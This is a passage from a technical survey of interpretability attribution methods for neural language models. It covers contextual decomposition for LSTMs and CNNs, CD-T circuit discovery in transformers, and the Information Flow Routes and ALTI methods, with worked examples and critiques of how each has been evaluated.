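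To get the hidden state, the method splits tanh(cₜ) between the two parts by the same averaging and multiplies each part by the whole output gate, which amounts to freezing the gate. Murdoch and colleagues report that splitting the gate too did not improve the results. After the last word, the output weights turn the relevant part of the hidden state into the phrase's score, in the same units as the logits.

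Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, say that one split takes about as much computation as one forward pass. But each phrase needs its own split, and a 40-word review contains 820 phrases if we count every run of adjacent words.

### Tests on sentiment

Murdoch and colleagues trained one LSTM on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of movie reviews with a human label on every phrase, and another on Yelp reviews. They first compared contextual decomposition's scores for single words with the coefficients of a logistic regression that ignores word order. The correlation was 0.758 on the movie reviews, compared with 0.724 for integrated gradients and at most 0.510 for the other methods. On Yelp it was 0.520, while an older LSTM decomposition reached 0.560.

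In "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. To test whether this was general, Murdoch and colleagues collected movie reviews in which a phrase covering one to two thirds of the text had the opposite label from the whole review. They measured how well each method's scores separated positive from negative phrases, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 for no separation and 1 for complete separation. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, the gradient 0.61, and leaving the phrase out 0.58. Integrated gradients reached only 0.33 and scored 87 percent of the positive phrases as negative. Part of the gap comes from the setup of the comparison, because three of the four other methods didn't score phrases directly and Murdoch and colleagues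 summed their word scores instead.

For negation they computed an interaction score:

score("not good") − score("not") − score("good")

Across the treebank, the scores for positive negations such as "isn't a bad film" were clearly separated from those for negative ones such as "isn't very interesting". Leaving words out, the only competing method that can produce such scores, gave distributions that overlapped around zero.

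All of these tests compare the scores with a human label or a simpler model, and neither shows how the LSTM reached its answer. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) object to the word correlations because an LSTM can use context that a bag of words ignores. They instead built a task with a known answer. An LSTM with one hidden unit reads a sequence and outputs the sum or difference of two marked numbers, so a good explanation should recover those numbers.

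On addition, contextual decomposition was nearly perfect, with correlations above 0.999. On subtraction, the correlations should be near 1 for the first number and −1 for the second, but they averaged −0.26 and −0.50 over 50 trained networks. LRP with the signal-take-all rule got 0.985 and −0.993. Arras and colleagues suspect the cause is saturated gates, where the sigmoid is nearly flat and the averaged shares become inaccurate. I found no test of that explanation in their experiments, but the failure is hard to dismiss because subtraction is about the simplest task that needs the gates.

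Contextual decomposition did much better on real sentences. Arras and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring words from correctly classified movie reviews and measured how far accuracy fell, on a scale where random deletion is 0 and deletion guided by occlusion is 100. The method scored 92, and LRP scored 97.

### Convolutional networks and the bias rule

Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) applied contextual decomposition to convolutional networks, which classify images by sliding small filters over them, in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*. Their first version extended the LSTM rules directly. It performed badly on deep networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and they then changed two of the rules.

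The LSTM rules keep the bias as a separate term until the gates multiply, but a convolutional layer passes its result straight to a ReLU. Singh and colleagues therefore introduced a rule that first divides the bias proportionally between the relevant and irrelevant parts. CD-T later adopted this rule.

The other change replaced the averaging at each ReLU. The relevant part of the output is now the ReLU of the relevant input alone, and the irrelevant part is the rest of the output. In the earlier example, ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, averaging gave shares of 2 and −1. Under the new rule, if the source of the 3 is chosen, it gets 3 and the irrelevant part is −2. If the source of the −2 is chosen, it gets 0, even though it lowered the output, and the irrelevant part is 1. Each split still adds up to the output of 1, but the two sources' scores add up to 3.

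The evidence for both changes is visual. On the image classifier VGG-16, dividing the bias made the heat maps less noisy, and the new ReLU rule stopped scores from growing implausibly large in parts of the image that shouldn't matter. Neither change made much difference on the smaller sentiment and digit models. Later work applied the rule to transformers, though this evidence for it is thin.

Because contextual decomposition can score any group of inputs, Singh and colleagues could also search for the groups worth showing. Their agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) starts from single words or image patches and repeatedly adds a neighbour to a group, preferring the additions that increase the group's score most. This builds a tree of phrases or image regions. For a photograph of a hockey puck, the tree showed that the classifier relied partly on the player's skates.

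The trees were tested on eleven graduate students who had taken a machine learning class. Each student saw explanations from two models and had to pick the more accurate model. The less accurate one was a copy of the other with some of its weights shuffled. For movie reviews, only ACD and plain contextual decomposition helped students do better than chance, and the difference between those two methods was not significant. On ImageNet, only ACD helped students do better than chance, but the p-values for its lead over the other methods were between 0.07 and 0.15. On handwritten digits, the methods performed similarly.

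The students also ranked explanations by how much they inspired trust in the model. ACD came first on both reviews and photographs, and both results were significant. Trust is a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct. The first task is a better test, but a student can still spot a damaged model from an explanation that gets its internal workings wrong.

### Choosing which interactions count

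The LSTM rules throw away an important term, like the 0.225 in the example, whenever a later word preserves information from an earlier one. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, point out that this matters for grammar. In "The boys near the car greet", the subject determines the form of the verb, but the words in between determine when that information should be used.

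The generalized contextual decomposition of Jumelet and colleagues lets the analyst choose which interactions count as relevant. The two products in the cell update expand into 15 cross-terms, and the original method counts five of them as relevant. The main setting of the generalized version adds the terms in which the phrase supplies the signal and outside words supply only the gate, but not those in which the roles are reversed. It also adds the product of the two biases at words inside the phrase. With the shares from the example, this would move −0.115 and 0.231 into the relevant part of "good", raising it from 0.750 to 0.866, and at the next word all of the 90 percent that survives would stay relevant. Other settings isolate the biases or exclude them. Jumelet and colleagues also split the output gate, and they let the bias take every position in the averaging instead of always putting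 it first.

They applied this to a two-layer LSTM language model trained on Wikipedia text. When another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The boys near the car", the model should prefer the verb form that matches the subject. The table shows how often it did so, in percent, when they kept only some of the terms.

| Subject / intervening noun | Full model | Subject's relevant part | Biases only | Subject, no bias terms |
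|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular / singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| Singular / plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| Plural / singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Plural / plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

The biases alone almost always favor the singular, even though the plural forms of these verbs were more than five times as common in the training text. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the model defaults to the singular and needs evidence from the subject to predict a plural verb.

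The singular rows are hard to interpret because the figures above include the output layer's own bias, which on average favours plural verbs. Without this bias, the subject's relevant part alone gets both singular conditions right more than 99 percent of the time, and the last column rises to 88.7 and 83.5. The singular default in the gates still holds after this correction, but the claim that singular subjects contribute little evidence is weaker.

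The model had a similar default for pronouns. The biases alone preferred "he" to "she" in every sentence tested. The full model preferred "he" only 1.2 percent of the time when both people in a sentence were unambiguously female, but 84.6 percent of the time when both had stereotypically female jobs. Here the default was also the more frequent word, by nearly four to one.

An appendix shows how much such numbers depend on convention. When the bias is fixed first in the averaging, as in the original method, accuracy without bias terms for a singular subject and a plural intervening noun is 14.3 percent instead of 60.5 percent. The finding has the same direction under both conventions but differs in size. Jumelet and colleagues discovered the effect of this choice only after peer review. They also describe the link between plural subjects and verbs as causal, although the accuracies come from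 decomposed scores rather than from rerunning the model with a different subject.

### The gap before transformers

*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei et al., 2019) raises a different objection, that the relevant part of a phrase always depends partly on the rest of the sentence. Both the averaging in the original method and the proportional bias rule use the sentence's irrelevant part, so the same phrase can get different scores in different sentences. This is a defect if we want to know what a phrase means to the model in general. It matters less for a circuit, since a component's contribution to a particular run ought to depend on the rest of that run.

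Their remedy averages the phrase's effect over sampled surrounding words, and they tested it on an LSTM and on BERT, an early transformer. On movie reviews, the original rules had a word correlation of 0.62 on the LSTM but only 0.23 on BERT. The rules for convolutional networks reached 0.25 on the LSTM and 0.31 on BERT, and the sampled version reached 0.72 and 0.55. These are again correlations with a bag-of-words model, so the objection from Arras and colleagues still applies. Even so, they suggest that rules tuned on one architecture may not transfer to another.

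Jin and colleagues applied their version to BERT without decomposing the softmax, and for short phrases they also didn't decompose the divisor in layer normalization. Jumelet and colleagues had left attention-based models for future work. Hsu and colleagues note that the bias rule already covers the linear maps that produce queries, keys and values, so only self-attention still needed a rule. They also note that all the earlier work had scored input features. A circuit search needs scores for attention heads and other internal components, and nobody had yet used contextual decomposition to produce them.

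## Contextual decomposition for transformers

CD-T adds the rule for self-attention that contextual decomposition lacked, and it follows the contribution of an attention head through the network instead of that of a phrase. Hsu and colleagues use the resulting scores to search for circuits, working backward from the output.

### Splitting a head's output

With a phrase, the first split is obvious. The embeddings of the words in the phrase are relevant, and all the others are irrelevant. A head, on the other hand, produces some output on every prompt, and much of that output may have nothing to do with the task. Hsu and colleagues therefore split the output a(x) of a head on prompt x around its mean μ over a set of reference prompts:

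relevant part β = a(x) − μ

irrelevant part γ = μ

Suppose a head outputs (5, 1) on this prompt and (4, −1) on average. Its relevant part is the difference, (1, 2). Most of the 5 is subtracted because the head outputs a 4 there on average.

Removing β would set the head's output to its mean, as mean ablation does. If every later step were linear, the relevant part that reaches the output would equal the change that mean ablation causes. Because the later steps aren't all linear, the two can differ by an amount that depends on the decomposition rules.

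Using the mean also reintroduces counterfactual inputs. For IOI, Hsu and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. For greater-than, they used 100 prompts with impossible completions, and for docstring completion, prompts with random variable names. These prompts don't have to be paired with the originals, since only their average matters, but someone still has to choose them. The claim that CD-T needs no "manually-crafted examples" therefore holds only if a suitable reference set already exists.

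### Through the attention layer

For a linear map, CD-T applies the matrix to each part separately and divides the bias in proportion to absolute size, the rule it takes from the convolutional version. This splits every query, key and value into a relevant and an irrelevant part. The attention rules are then:

relevant score = β_query · β_key / √d

relevant weights = softmax(relevant scores)

relevant output = Σ relevant weight · β_value

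where d is the length of the key vector and the sum runs over positions. (In a model like GPT-2, a mask first removes the positions that come later in the text.) At each step the irrelevant part is whatever remains of the actual quantity after subtracting the relevant part. The two parts therefore always add up to the model's real activation. That is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because any relevant part at all would pass the same test.

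A simple example is a head with one-dimensional queries and keys and a two-token input. The source has affected both positions, and the head is computing its output at position 2.

| Quantity | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query at position 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Key at position 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Key at position 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score for position 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Score for position 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
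| Weight on position 1 | 0.731 | 0.150 | 0.881 |
| Weight on position 2 | 0.269 | −0.150 | 0.119 |
| Value at position 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Value at position 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output | 1.462 | 0.859 | 2.321 |

The relevant output is 0.731 · 2 = 1.462. With the attention weights frozen, it would have been 0.881 · 2 = 1.762. *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers* (Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of CD-T that froze the weights and split only the values, and reports that this was easier to implement and reliable.

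The newer rule gives an odd result when the source affects only the values. Suppose the totals in the table stay the same, but the query and both keys are entirely irrelevant. Both relevant scores are then 0, so the softmax gives each key the default weight of one half, and the relevant output is ½ · 2 = 1. This differs from the 1.762 given by freezing the weights or by deleting the source, which agree because the weights no longer depend on the source. It also differs from the result of CD-T's own principle, which is to keep only the terms that depend solely on the relevant part. Read strictly, that principle gives 0, because the actual weights come entirely from the irrelevant part.

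When the scores are zero, each token's relevant weight is smaller in a longer text. At the end of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a head can attend to 14 tokens, so each gets a relevant weight of 1/14. Even if the head actually puts 90 percent of its attention on "Mary", CD-T passes on only about 7 percent of the part of the value there that the source supplied, the same share as from a token that the head ignores. Small scores have a similar effect because they also produce nearly uniform weights.

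A source that affects only the query has the opposite problem. Its relevant values are all zero, so its relevant output is zero whatever the attention weights are. In the example, suppose the source contributes 1 of the query's total of 2 and affects nothing else. Without it, the weight on position 1 would fall from 0.881 to 0.731 and the output from 2.321 to 2.097, but CD-T attributes none of this difference to the source. Every "source alone" rule has this flaw, so it misses the effects of heads that work by changing where other heads attend.

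None of this affects the share that travels straight down the residual stream, so CD-T scores favour direct contributions over those that go through another head's attention. Hsu and colleagues noticed that the typical size of a head's score varies by layer, which they attributed to "the numerical effects of propagation", and they divide each score by the average for its layer. The thinning of the weights is plausibly part of the cause, though their experiments don't isolate it.

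### Normalization and MLPs

In GPT-2 small, there are seven MLPs between an attention head in layer 5 (counting from zero) and the output, each preceded by a layer normalization. Hsu and colleagues don't state a rule for decomposing MLPs or layer normalization. They refer to earlier work on contextual decomposition, which handles activation functions with an averaging rule in LSTMs and a different, later rule in convolutional networks.

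The first version of CD-T gives the averaging rule, while the general principle in the second version suggests the convolutional rule. Neither version specifies how to handle the divisor in layer normalization. Freezing it is simplest, but the scores will depend on this choice too.

Anyone who reimplements the method from its equations therefore has to fill these gaps. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a software library of 13 circuit discovery methods, did so for GPT-2, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and several other model families. It needed two further rules for features that GPT-2 lacks. One covers rotary position embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating its query and key, and the other divides the cross-terms in gated MLPs. Seth and colleagues call both rules "documented approximations".

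Hsu and colleagues describe their equations as having "no approximations", and contrast them with attribution patching, which estimates a patching effect from a slope. This is true in the sense that CD-T isn't estimating some other quantity that could be measured exactly. There is no such quantity, because the relevant part is defined only by the rules that produce it.

### The search

The algorithm builds a circuit from the output backward:

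1. Make the model's output the target.
2. For each head upstream of the target, split its output around the mean, carry both parts forward to the target, and compute a relevance score.
3. Divide each score by the average for its layer.
4. Add the highest-scoring heads to the circuit, for example the top 5 percent.
5. Remove any of these heads whose removal improves the circuit's task score.
6. Stop if the circuit performs well enough or has stopped improving. Otherwise, make the heads just added the new targets and return to step 2.

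The relevance score combines all routes from a head to its target, whether direct or through other components. CD-T circuits are therefore sets of nodes without edges, unlike ACDC circuits.

Hsu and colleagues suggest applying the task metric to the relevant part of the output. This is natural for IOI, where the metric is a difference between two logits, because a head's share of each logit gives its share of the difference. It is less natural for greater-than, where the metric is a difference in probabilities, because converting part of the logits into probabilities doesn't give part of the model's probabilities.

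When the target is another head, there is no task metric to apply, so they measure size instead:

relevance of s to t = ‖β_t‖₁ / ‖γ_t‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. With several targets, the algorithm adds up the ratios. If the relevant part at the target is (0.3, −0.1) and the irrelevant part is (1, 1), the score is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2. A relevant part of (−0.3, 0.1) gets the same 0.2, though it pushes the target in exactly the opposite direction. The score also doesn't reveal whether the push matters for the task at all.

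Hsu and colleagues acknowledge the missing sign but see an advantage in it, because a search for large contributions of either sign can find heads that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. Step 5 can then remove any heads that make the circuit worse.

That step is an intervention, however. To find out whether a head helps, the algorithm has to run the model with everything outside the candidate circuit ablated, then repeat the run without that head. The test for stopping needs ablated runs as well. So while the ranking of heads comes from decomposition, the final choice of heads partly comes from the kind of experiment that decomposition was supposed to replace. (Hsu and colleagues say that pruning was sometimes unnecessary.)

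An appendix describes one more adjustment, made because repeatedly applying the equations can become numerically unstable, especially where the relevant and irrelevant parts have opposite signs. In such entries, the algorithm sets one part to zero and the other to their sum. For example, 3 relevant and −2 irrelevant become either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. The total stays correct, but the split no longer shows the cancellation, which again makes suppression harder to see. If the source supplied the −2, it is credited with either no contribution or a positive one.

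### Agreement with the manual circuits

Hsu and colleagues tested CD-T on IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small and on docstring completion in the four-layer attention-only model. They compared it with ACDC and edge attribution patching, both adapted to score nodes. They used 25 prompts to find the IOI circuit and 100 for each of the other two, then evaluated each circuit on another 100. The docstring model completes only 60 to 65 percent of its prompts correctly, so they kept just the prompts it got right.

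The first test measured how well each method recovered the attention heads in the manual circuits. It used ROC AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen head from the manual circuit ranks above a randomly chosen head outside it. Random guessing scores 50 percent, and a perfect ranking scores 100 percent. CD-T averaged 97 percent over the three tasks. Edge attribution patching did slightly worse than CD-T on IOI and greater-than, and ACDC did no better than the others on any task. CD-T ran in seconds, while ACDC often took hours.

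Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the manual circuits aren't ground truth. The IOI reference list also has a small error. It includes layer 11, head 0, where the analysis of the task has the negative name mover at layer 11, head 10. If the code has the same error, it affects one of the 26 heads for all three methods.

CD-T's published docstring circuit has ten entries, but one head appears twice, leaving nine distinct heads out of the model's 32. Five are among the eight heads in the manual circuit, and three more are heads that the manual analysis added later to improve performance. The remaining head, (0, 0), is in neither group. CD-T's circuit also misses three of the original eight heads.

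For IOI, Hsu and colleagues traced the circuit step by step, choosing the token positions by following the manual analysis instead of running the automatic search. They looked for heads relevant to:

- the output. This step found the three main name movers, both negative name movers and three of the backup name movers.
- the name movers, at the last position. It found three of the four S-inhibition heads, along with some other heads that looked relevant.
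- the S-inhibition heads, at the second "John". The manual analysis has four induction heads here, which detect a repeated token by looking at what followed it before. CD-T found three of them, but had (5, 10) in place of (6, 9).
- the induction heads. A single head, (3, 0), mostly drowned out the other heads that detect duplicate tokens. At the token after the first "John", CD-T found the expected head (4, 11), with (2, 2) a strong candidate, but also several heads that the manual analysis doesn't include.

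The S-inhibition result is hard to reconcile with the attention equations. S-inhibition heads write to the last position, where they change the name movers' queries. GPT-2 can't send information back to earlier positions, so the values at "Mary" and the first "John" contain nothing from these heads. Under the printed rules, an S-inhibition head's relevant part can enter a name mover's output only through the value at the last position, even though the head works by changing the query. Its high score may therefore reflect how much it writes to that position instead of how it redirects attention.

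Scoring the heads against the name movers' queries would be a better test because it stops before the softmax. Hsu and colleagues tried scoring against queries, keys and values and found the results "qualitatively similar", which is reassuring about which heads CD-T picks out but not about its account of how they act.

### How well the circuits perform

The next test compared the circuits with random sets of heads. Hsu and colleagues describe their circuits as "80% more faithful" than random ones, meaning that the CD-T circuit beat at least 80 percent of the random circuits, not that its faithfulness was 80 percent higher. This held against random circuits with up to about 60 percent of the model's nodes for IOI and greater-than, and up to 80 percent for docstring completion. The CD-T circuits contained 0.4 percent of the nodes for IOI (where each head counts separately at each position),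 5.5 percent for greater-than and 31.3 percent for docstring completion.

This rules out luck, but random circuits are easy to outperform. If a task needed eight particular heads, a circuit made of a random 60 percent of the model would include all eight less than 2 percent of the time.

Comparing against the manual circuits is harder. The greater-than score in the table is the probability difference. The docstring score is the logit of the correct variable name minus the highest logit among the other names in the function definition.

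| Circuit | Task score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, full model | 0.817 | 99.2% |
| Greater-than, manual | 0.768 | 98.9% |
| Greater-than, CD-T | 0.761 | 98.1% |
| Docstring, full model | 3.661 | 100% |
| Docstring, manual (8 heads) | 2.884 | 54% |
| Docstring, manual with 3 more heads | 3.524 | 66% |
| Docstring, CD-T | 3.235 | 57% |

On the greater-than task, the CD-T circuit keeps 93 percent of the full model's score with about eight of the 144 heads. Both circuits also keep all 12 MLPs, which do most of the computation, so the result concerns only which heads feed them.

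On docstring completion, the three circuits' scores follow their sizes, so they give little reason to prefer either method. The right-hand column is more worrying because it shows that a circuit can come close to the full model's average score and still fail on many prompts. The CD-T circuit reaches 88 percent of that average but answers only 57 percent of the prompts correctly, while the full model answers all of them correctly.

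Calculating faithfulness also requires the score with all heads ablated. Hsu and colleagues give this as −2.095 for both tasks, but the greater-than score is a difference between two probabilities and can't go below −1, so that figure must be a mistake. If −2.095 is the score for docstring completion, faithfulness on that task is 0.93 for CD-T, compared with 0.87 and 0.98 for the smaller and larger manual circuits.

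In the last test, Hsu and colleagues added heads one at a time in order of importance and tracked faithfulness. CD-T reached a faithfulness of 1 with fewer nodes than edge attribution patching on all three tasks. This means only that the circuit's average score matches the full model's, though they call it perfect replication of the model's behaviour. A circuit can reach 1 early by leaving out heads that make the right answer less likely. At the same size, the manual circuits were more faithful than those found by either method.

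### Natural text and larger models

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cover only small models and only attention heads, although the equations could in principle score MLPs. The search also needs tuning, because the distribution of head scores varies so much between cases that they found no single rule for how many heads to keep. They leave finding one to future work.

The first version of CD-T had a more realistic task but weaker results. The model was BERT, trained to read a prostate cancer grade from pathology reports that averaged 471 tokens. CD-T's circuit recovered 46.0 percent of the logit for the correct grade, compared with 41.9 percent for path patching and about 1 percent for random heads. But CD-T's circuit had 30 nodes and path patching's had only 18, so its higher score may come from size alone.

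Hsu and colleagues also used the first version to score words and phrases. In a study with eleven graduate students, CD-T's explanations were better than SHAP's or LIME's at helping them pick the more accurate of two classifiers. Integrated gradients did about as well as CD-T on movie reviews and better on news articles.

The most substantial later use is by Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*. They wanted to find the heads that classify sentiment in Indonesian text, using instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Ordinary reviews have no obvious counterfactual, and the unsigned score can pick heads that oppose the right label. They changed both parts of the method. Their mean comes from ordinary examples with equal numbers from each label, and their score at the output has a sign:

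score = β(correct label) − average of β(other labels)

where β(label) is the head's relevant part in that label's logit. For targets inside the network, they take the corresponding direction from the unembedding matrix and measure how far the relevant part points along it. This restores the sign at a price. A head that works by steering other heads has no reason to write in the direction of the answer, so the score can miss it, just as direct logit attribution does.

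After pruning, the circuit in the smaller model had about 63 of 512 heads. Nur'aini and colleagues compared it with sets of the same size chosen in other ways. The first column below is the share of the model's accuracy that remains when only those heads are active, and the second is the share lost when only those heads are ablated.

| Heads chosen | Accuracy kept | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| CD-T circuit | 81.0% | 52.8% |
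| Most negative scores | 39.1% | 3.9% |
| Scores near zero | 41.2% | 1.8% |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 43.0% | 14.1% |

The first column isn't corrected for guessing, so even poor choices keep around 40 percent. The second column is more informative, and there the circuit clearly matters. In the larger model, ablating the circuit lowered accuracy by 53.9 percent, while ablating random heads outside it lowered accuracy by 4.3 percent. But ablating the heads with the most negative scores lowered accuracy by 31.3 percent. Removing those heads should have raised accuracy if they opposed the right answer, so the sign of the score is unreliable for at least some of them.

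These controls show that CD-T can find important heads in ordinary text, but not that it finds them better than patching would, because every control set comes from CD-T's ranking or from outside its circuit.

Nur'aini and colleagues then used the circuit to decide which heads to train when adapting the model to four regional languages. Training the circuit averaged 54.4 percent accuracy in the new languages, compared with 53.6 percent for training random heads outside it. Training the circuit also better preserved other abilities, such as topic classification, where the model scored 69.3 percent compared with 64.3 percent. In the larger model, however, training random heads gave slightly higher accuracy on topic classification, at 70.3 percent compared with 68.5 percent.

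## Information flow routes through the residual stream

CD-T starts from a head and propagates its contribution forward to a target, so it needs a separate decomposition for each head. *Information Flow Routes* (IFR; Ferrando and Voita, 2024) works in the opposite direction. It runs the model once on an ordinary prompt and finds which vectors make up most of the final residual stream. It then repeats this for the earlier states those vectors came from, until it reaches the embeddings. IFR needs no counterfactual prompt or mean over a reference set.

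The graph differs from those in earlier sections. A node in IFR is a state of the residual stream at one token position, either just after an attention layer or just after an MLP. Heads and MLPs are edges. A single head supplies several edges, one for each position it reads from, and the residual connection is a further edge that carries each state forward unchanged. Each node is then the sum of the vectors on its incoming edges:

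state after attention = previous state + one vector per head and source position

state after MLP = state after attention + MLP output

### Scoring an edge

IFR treats an edge as important if its vector lies close to the sum. For a node y = z₁ + … + zₘ,

proximity(zⱼ, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖y − zⱼ‖₁, 0)

importance(zⱼ, y) = proximity(zⱼ, y) / Σₖ proximity(zₖ, y)

where ‖·‖₁ again adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A vector equal to the whole sum has the highest possible proximity, and a vector no closer to the sum than zero is gets nothing. The division makes the importances at each node add up to one.

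Take a state with two coordinates and two incoming edges:

| | Vector | Distance to the sum | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First edge | (3, 1) | 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 1 |
| Second edge | (1, −1) | 4 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 0 |
| Sum | (4, 0) | | | |

The second edge scores nothing, although it supplies a quarter of the first coordinate.

The formula can be read one coordinate at a time. An entry counts in full if it has the same sign as the sum's entry and is no larger in size. If it is larger, it counts as the size of the sum's entry minus the excess. An entry of the opposite sign subtracts its whole size. The first vector therefore scores 3 on the first coordinate and −1 on the second, where the sum is 0 and any nonzero entry is excess. The second vector scores 1 and −1.

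Both vectors lose proximity where they cancel each other, and strong cancellation can make the importance score misleading or undefined. If the stream holds (10, 0) and a head adds (−4, 0), the new state is (6, 0). The old stream has a proximity of 2 and the head has a proximity of 0, so the head's importance is zero even though it removed 40 percent of what was there. If the head adds (−6, 0) instead, both proximities are zero and the importance formula divides zero by zero. Division by zero is unlikely with hundreds of coordinates, but a head that mainly erases what is in the stream will still tend to score low.

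The score also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the example by 45 degrees turns the two vectors into (1.41, 2.83) and (1.41, 0), and their sum into (2.83, 2.83). All lengths and angles stay the same, but the importances become 0.75 and 0.25. This matters because the axes of the residual stream are partly arbitrary. In a model with RMSNorm, one can fold the normalization's learned scales into the neighbouring weight matrices, then rotate the stream and adjust the matrices to compensate, without changing any output. Two copies of a model could therefore compute the same thing through the same heads but have different routes.

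Euclidean distance would remove this dependence. The proximity measure comes from ALTI, an earlier method for scoring input tokens that Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) designed in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. They avoided Euclidean distance because a few coordinates in transformer representations take disproportionately large values, and squaring lets those coordinates dominate. Adding up absolute values limits the problem, but it ties the score to one set of axes.

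### Attention in pieces, MLPs whole

For attention, IFR uses the fact that a head is linear once its weights are constant. The vector that head h brings from position j to position i is

Aᵢⱼ · W_O · W_V · L · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, L is the layer normalization as a linear map, and W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices. IFR freezes both the attention weight Aᵢⱼ and the standard deviation inside L.

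With the attention weights frozen, no edge runs through a head's queries or keys. As with CD-T, the S-inhibition heads can therefore get credit only for how much they write to the last position, not for changing where the name movers attend.

IFR handles MLPs more simply, treating each MLP's output as a single vector that it doesn't divide among the MLP's inputs or neurons. When the search reaches an MLP, it moves on to the state that the MLP read and traces what formed that whole state, without identifying which part of it affected the MLP's output. On the greater-than task, a head that brings the start year to MLP 10 would be included only if its share of the entire residual stream were large enough, even though the MLP may not need most of that stream.

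Keeping MLPs whole also inflates their scores relative to attention heads. Suppose the stream holds (6, 0) and the next layer adds (4, 0). If that layer is an MLP, its importance is 0.4. If it is an attention layer in GPT-2 small at the end of the Mary-and-John prompt, 12 heads read from 14 tokens, so the addition is split into 168 pieces. If the pieces are equal, each has an importance of about 0.002. Ferrando and Voita set their threshold between 0.01 and 0.04 and applied it to the pieces before adding up across heads, so the graph would omit this attention layer. They acknowledge that MLPs score higher partly because they aren't split, and suggest a separate threshold, which they didn't try. The example is extreme, but the same effect lowers the scores of heads that spread their attention over many tokens, and it grows with the length of the prompt.

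The search itself is short:

1. Start at the final residual state of the position that predicts the next token.
2. Compute the importance of every edge into that state.
3. Keep the edges whose importance exceeds a threshold τ, along with the states they come from.
4. Repeat from step 2 for each of those states until the search reaches the embeddings.

The importances of the edges into a node add up to one, regardless of how much that node mattered. A chain of three edges, each with importance 0.05, therefore passes a threshold of 0.03, although the product of their importances is only about 0.0001. The threshold applies to an edge's share of the next state, so an edge that passes it can still have a much smaller share of the final state.

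### Tracing a particular logit

The algorithm doesn't use logits. The researcher chooses a starting position, and the routes are the same whether the question is why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" or why it predicts a name at all. In the example with the sum (4, 0), suppose that the logit difference is the second coordinate. The two edges then contribute 1 and −1 to it, but IFR gives the first edge all of the importance. The score describes what formed a state, not how that state affected the answer, and a large vector can be irrelevant to the answer.

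ALTI has the same limitation, but it does keep track of shares across layers. Ferrando and colleagues combine all the heads, so that each attention layer has one vector per source token, with the residual connection included in the token's own vector. Their scores for a layer form a matrix C, whose entry cᵢⱼ is the share of position i's new state that came from position j. Multiplying the matrices for successive layers gives each input token's share of a later state:

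R = Cᴸ · … · C² · C¹

An earlier method scored each vector only by its Euclidean length. ALTI also considers direction, because a long vector can point away from the sum it is part of. ALTI leaves out MLPs. IFR borrows only ALTI's single-step score and adds MLP edges and the search.

The evidence for ALTI comes from deleting input tokens. On sentiment and subject-verb agreement tasks with BERT and two related models, removing the tokens that ALTI ranked highest lowered the probability of the predicted class more than removing those chosen by gradient methods. The gap was small on short sentences and clear on longer reviews. This supports using ALTI to rank input tokens, but it doesn't show that ALTI identifies the right heads.

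ALTI-Logit adds the missing target. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, first apply direct logit attribution to each vector at the final position. This gives the number of logits that each source position supplies at each attention layer. They then use ALTI's matrices to divide that number among the input tokens mixed together at the source position:

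logits from input token s at layer l = Σⱼ (logits from position j at layer l) · (share of s in position j's state)

In an illustration with "Once upon a", two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits to the prediction "time". The token "upon" makes up half of the first position's state and a quarter of the second's, so its score is 10 · ½ + 4 · ¼ = 6. The score for a logit difference is the score for the chosen token minus the score for the rejected one.

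Only the last step of this calculation depends on the chosen token. The shares ½ and ¼ would be the same for any prediction, even if the half of the state that came from "upon" had supplied none of the 10 logits. As Arras and colleagues point out, ALTI-Logit also doesn't trace the MLPs' contributions any further back. On a task like greater-than, much of the score would stay with the late MLPs, so it wouldn't show which tokens affected their output.

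Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on pairs of possible next words where grammar determines the answer, such as "has" and "have". A good explanation should rank the deciding word, here the subject, near the top. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit did this better than methods that use gradients or delete words, including on IOI. A version that skipped the ALTI step performed about as well overall but worse when the deciding word was far from the prediction.

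Arras and colleagues found that the subject-verb test wrongly counted the first subject in the sentence as the right answer, even if it belonged to a different verb. They built a corrected dataset and scored each method by the average of one divided by the subject's rank, so a perfect score is 1. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit scored 0.81, up from about 0.60 in the flawed test, and LRP scored 0.71. On Llama-3.2-1B, ALTI-Logit fell to 0.62, while AttnLRP, a version of LRP that also assigns relevance to queries and keys, scored 0.81. They could not explain why the order changed between model families. One difference was that on the Llama model, ALTI-Logit also gave a high score to the beginning-of-text token.

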